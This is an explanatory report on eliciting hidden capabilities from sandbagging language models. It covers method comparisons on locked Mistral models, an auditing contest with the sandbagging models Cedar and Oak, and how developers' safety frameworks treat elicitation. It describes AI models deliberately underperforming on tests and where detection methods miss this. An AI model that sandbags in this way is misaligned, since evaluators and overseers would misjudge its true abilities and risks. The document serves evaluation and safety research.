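Fine-tuning does not always beat simpler methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on four sandbagging versions of Mistral. Its own method alters attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives accuracy after elicitation.

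| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
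| Altering attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt recovered far more of the hidden ability than either kind of fine-tuning. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both models. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot across the five trials, so a single result could depend heavily on luck.

These results appear to conflict with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, but the locks may have differed. For multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues included a correct worked example in the prompt while they locked the model, so it learned to answer badly despite the example, and prompting with examples sometimes failed to unlock it. A few examples might unlock a model that was locked without worked examples in its prompts. Differences in the number of demonstrations and the training settings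 could also explain part of the conflict.

No method was best on all four models, so an evaluator should try several and keep the highest score if the model does about as well on new questions. The new questions are needed because luck tends to inflate the highest of many scores. If a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent at each of ten points in its fine-tuning, and the evaluator gives it a separate test of 100 questions at each point, the highest of the ten scores will average about 58 per cent.

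### Telling elicitation from teaching

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have drawn out a hidden ability or taught a new one. In the second phase of the auditing contest, the blue team could train the models and had 80 more person-hours. For each test, the team took one successful answer from a stronger Claude model and fine-tuned the suspect model on it many times. It kept the version that gained the most on the test, which can inflate the result.

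Training on a single demonstration restored Cedar's full performance, and the team correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger. The training always raised Cedar's score above what it achieved with the password, so it probably did more than restore the hidden ability. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, and the team ran out of time to train it on tasks with tools. Taylor and colleagues did that training after the contest, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so well over half of the gain from training went beyond the hidden ability the password revealed.

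Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team wrongly kept suspecting it. Teaching was clearest in noughts and crosses, where most models scored close to 100 per cent after one demonstration. Their opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. By the end of this phase, the team had classified two of the five models correctly.

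To make the distinction easier, an evaluator can give the same training to a reference model known to be honest and check whether the suspect model gains much more. If the suspect gains 40 points and the reference gains 10, the extra 30 points need an explanation. The comparison is much weaker if the models differ in size or earlier training. In the contest, for example, both sandbaggers came from a 70-billion-parameter model, but the reference model had 8 billion parameters. An earlier version of the suspect model would usually be a closer match.

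A gain is stronger evidence that the model already had an ability when the demonstrations contain little information. Three hundred correct options on four-choice questions contain at most 600 bits, about as much as 75 typed characters. The questions themselves contain more information, but few facts that would help answer other questions. Such a small set could hardly teach a model the law, biology and mathematics in MMLU, so most of a large gain must come from knowledge the model already had. A gain from a long transcript of a solved hacking puzzle is much weaker evidence, because the transcript may contain commands that work on other puzzles.

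Testing the model on subjects absent from the demonstrations helps for the same reason. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its performance on others. But the reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions after training on a programming task, so such gains alone do not show that a model was sandbagging. Training on other tests would probably not have revealed Oak's sandbagging, because it was narrow.

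Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on weak answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Scores still rose slightly on two of four tasks, perhaps because any further training can disturb a lock. This rise was far too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations. Le and colleagues ran similar checks on grafting. Changing a random direction recovered little or nothing, and grafting did not harm the honest version of the model, so the gains were not a side effect of disturbing the network.

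The distinction, like the definition of a hidden capability, hardly matters if criminals could obtain the weights and fine-tune the model themselves. It matters more when someone accuses a model of sandbagging or claims that a training method removed an ability. Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers train models directly on the tested tasks in case they are sandbagging. They caution that their locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

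### Elicitation in official safety frameworks

The major developers' frameworks call for serious testing but give little guidance on how much elicitation is enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example by testing a model's abilities. Anthropic must describe these tests and their results in regular risk reports. The policy sets no minimum number of prompts, demonstrations or training runs.

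Anthropic's original 2023 policy gave a figure of 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated. The current version has dropped that requirement too. A fixed share of compute would be easy to check but could be spent badly. Matching an adversary is a better goal in principle, but the evaluator has to guess how skilled and well funded the adversary will be.

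OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company measures the "full extent" of a model's abilities before release and during development. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true score. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the company planned to run frequent tests that need few resources and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

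OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with laws in California and the European Union. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better methods may appear later. It also describes safety margins and says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This protects against some failures of elicitation, but the framework's account of risk acceptance doesn't say how much elicitation effort is needed before a model can count as below the threshold.

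METR (2024) published an example protocol in March of that year. Its elicitation guidelines are voluntary, and METR says they could help with any test of ability. PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, an automated summary, describes a process of basic elicitation, study of the model's failures and then targeted work on them. The process focuses effort on problems that someone could realistically fix, such as a misused tool. METR also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some of its failures as spurious.

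The UK AI Security Institute took part in the auditing contest, which led to the advice to train models on the tested tasks. This advice is more concrete than anything in the two companies' policies, but it is a research recommendation with no legal force, and it does not specify how many demonstrations or training runs to use. The contest allowed up to sixteen demonstrations for each test, and the blue team used one.

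A low score is hard to interpret unless the developer says how much effort went into drawing out the ability. One developer might try three prompts and another might fine-tune on 500 demonstrations, and both could say they had made a significant effort. Developers would tell readers more by publishing the score at each level of effort. If the score rises from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent as the number of demonstrations doubles and doubles again, more demonstrations would probably raise it further. If it stays at 20 per cent, more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help, although a different method still might.
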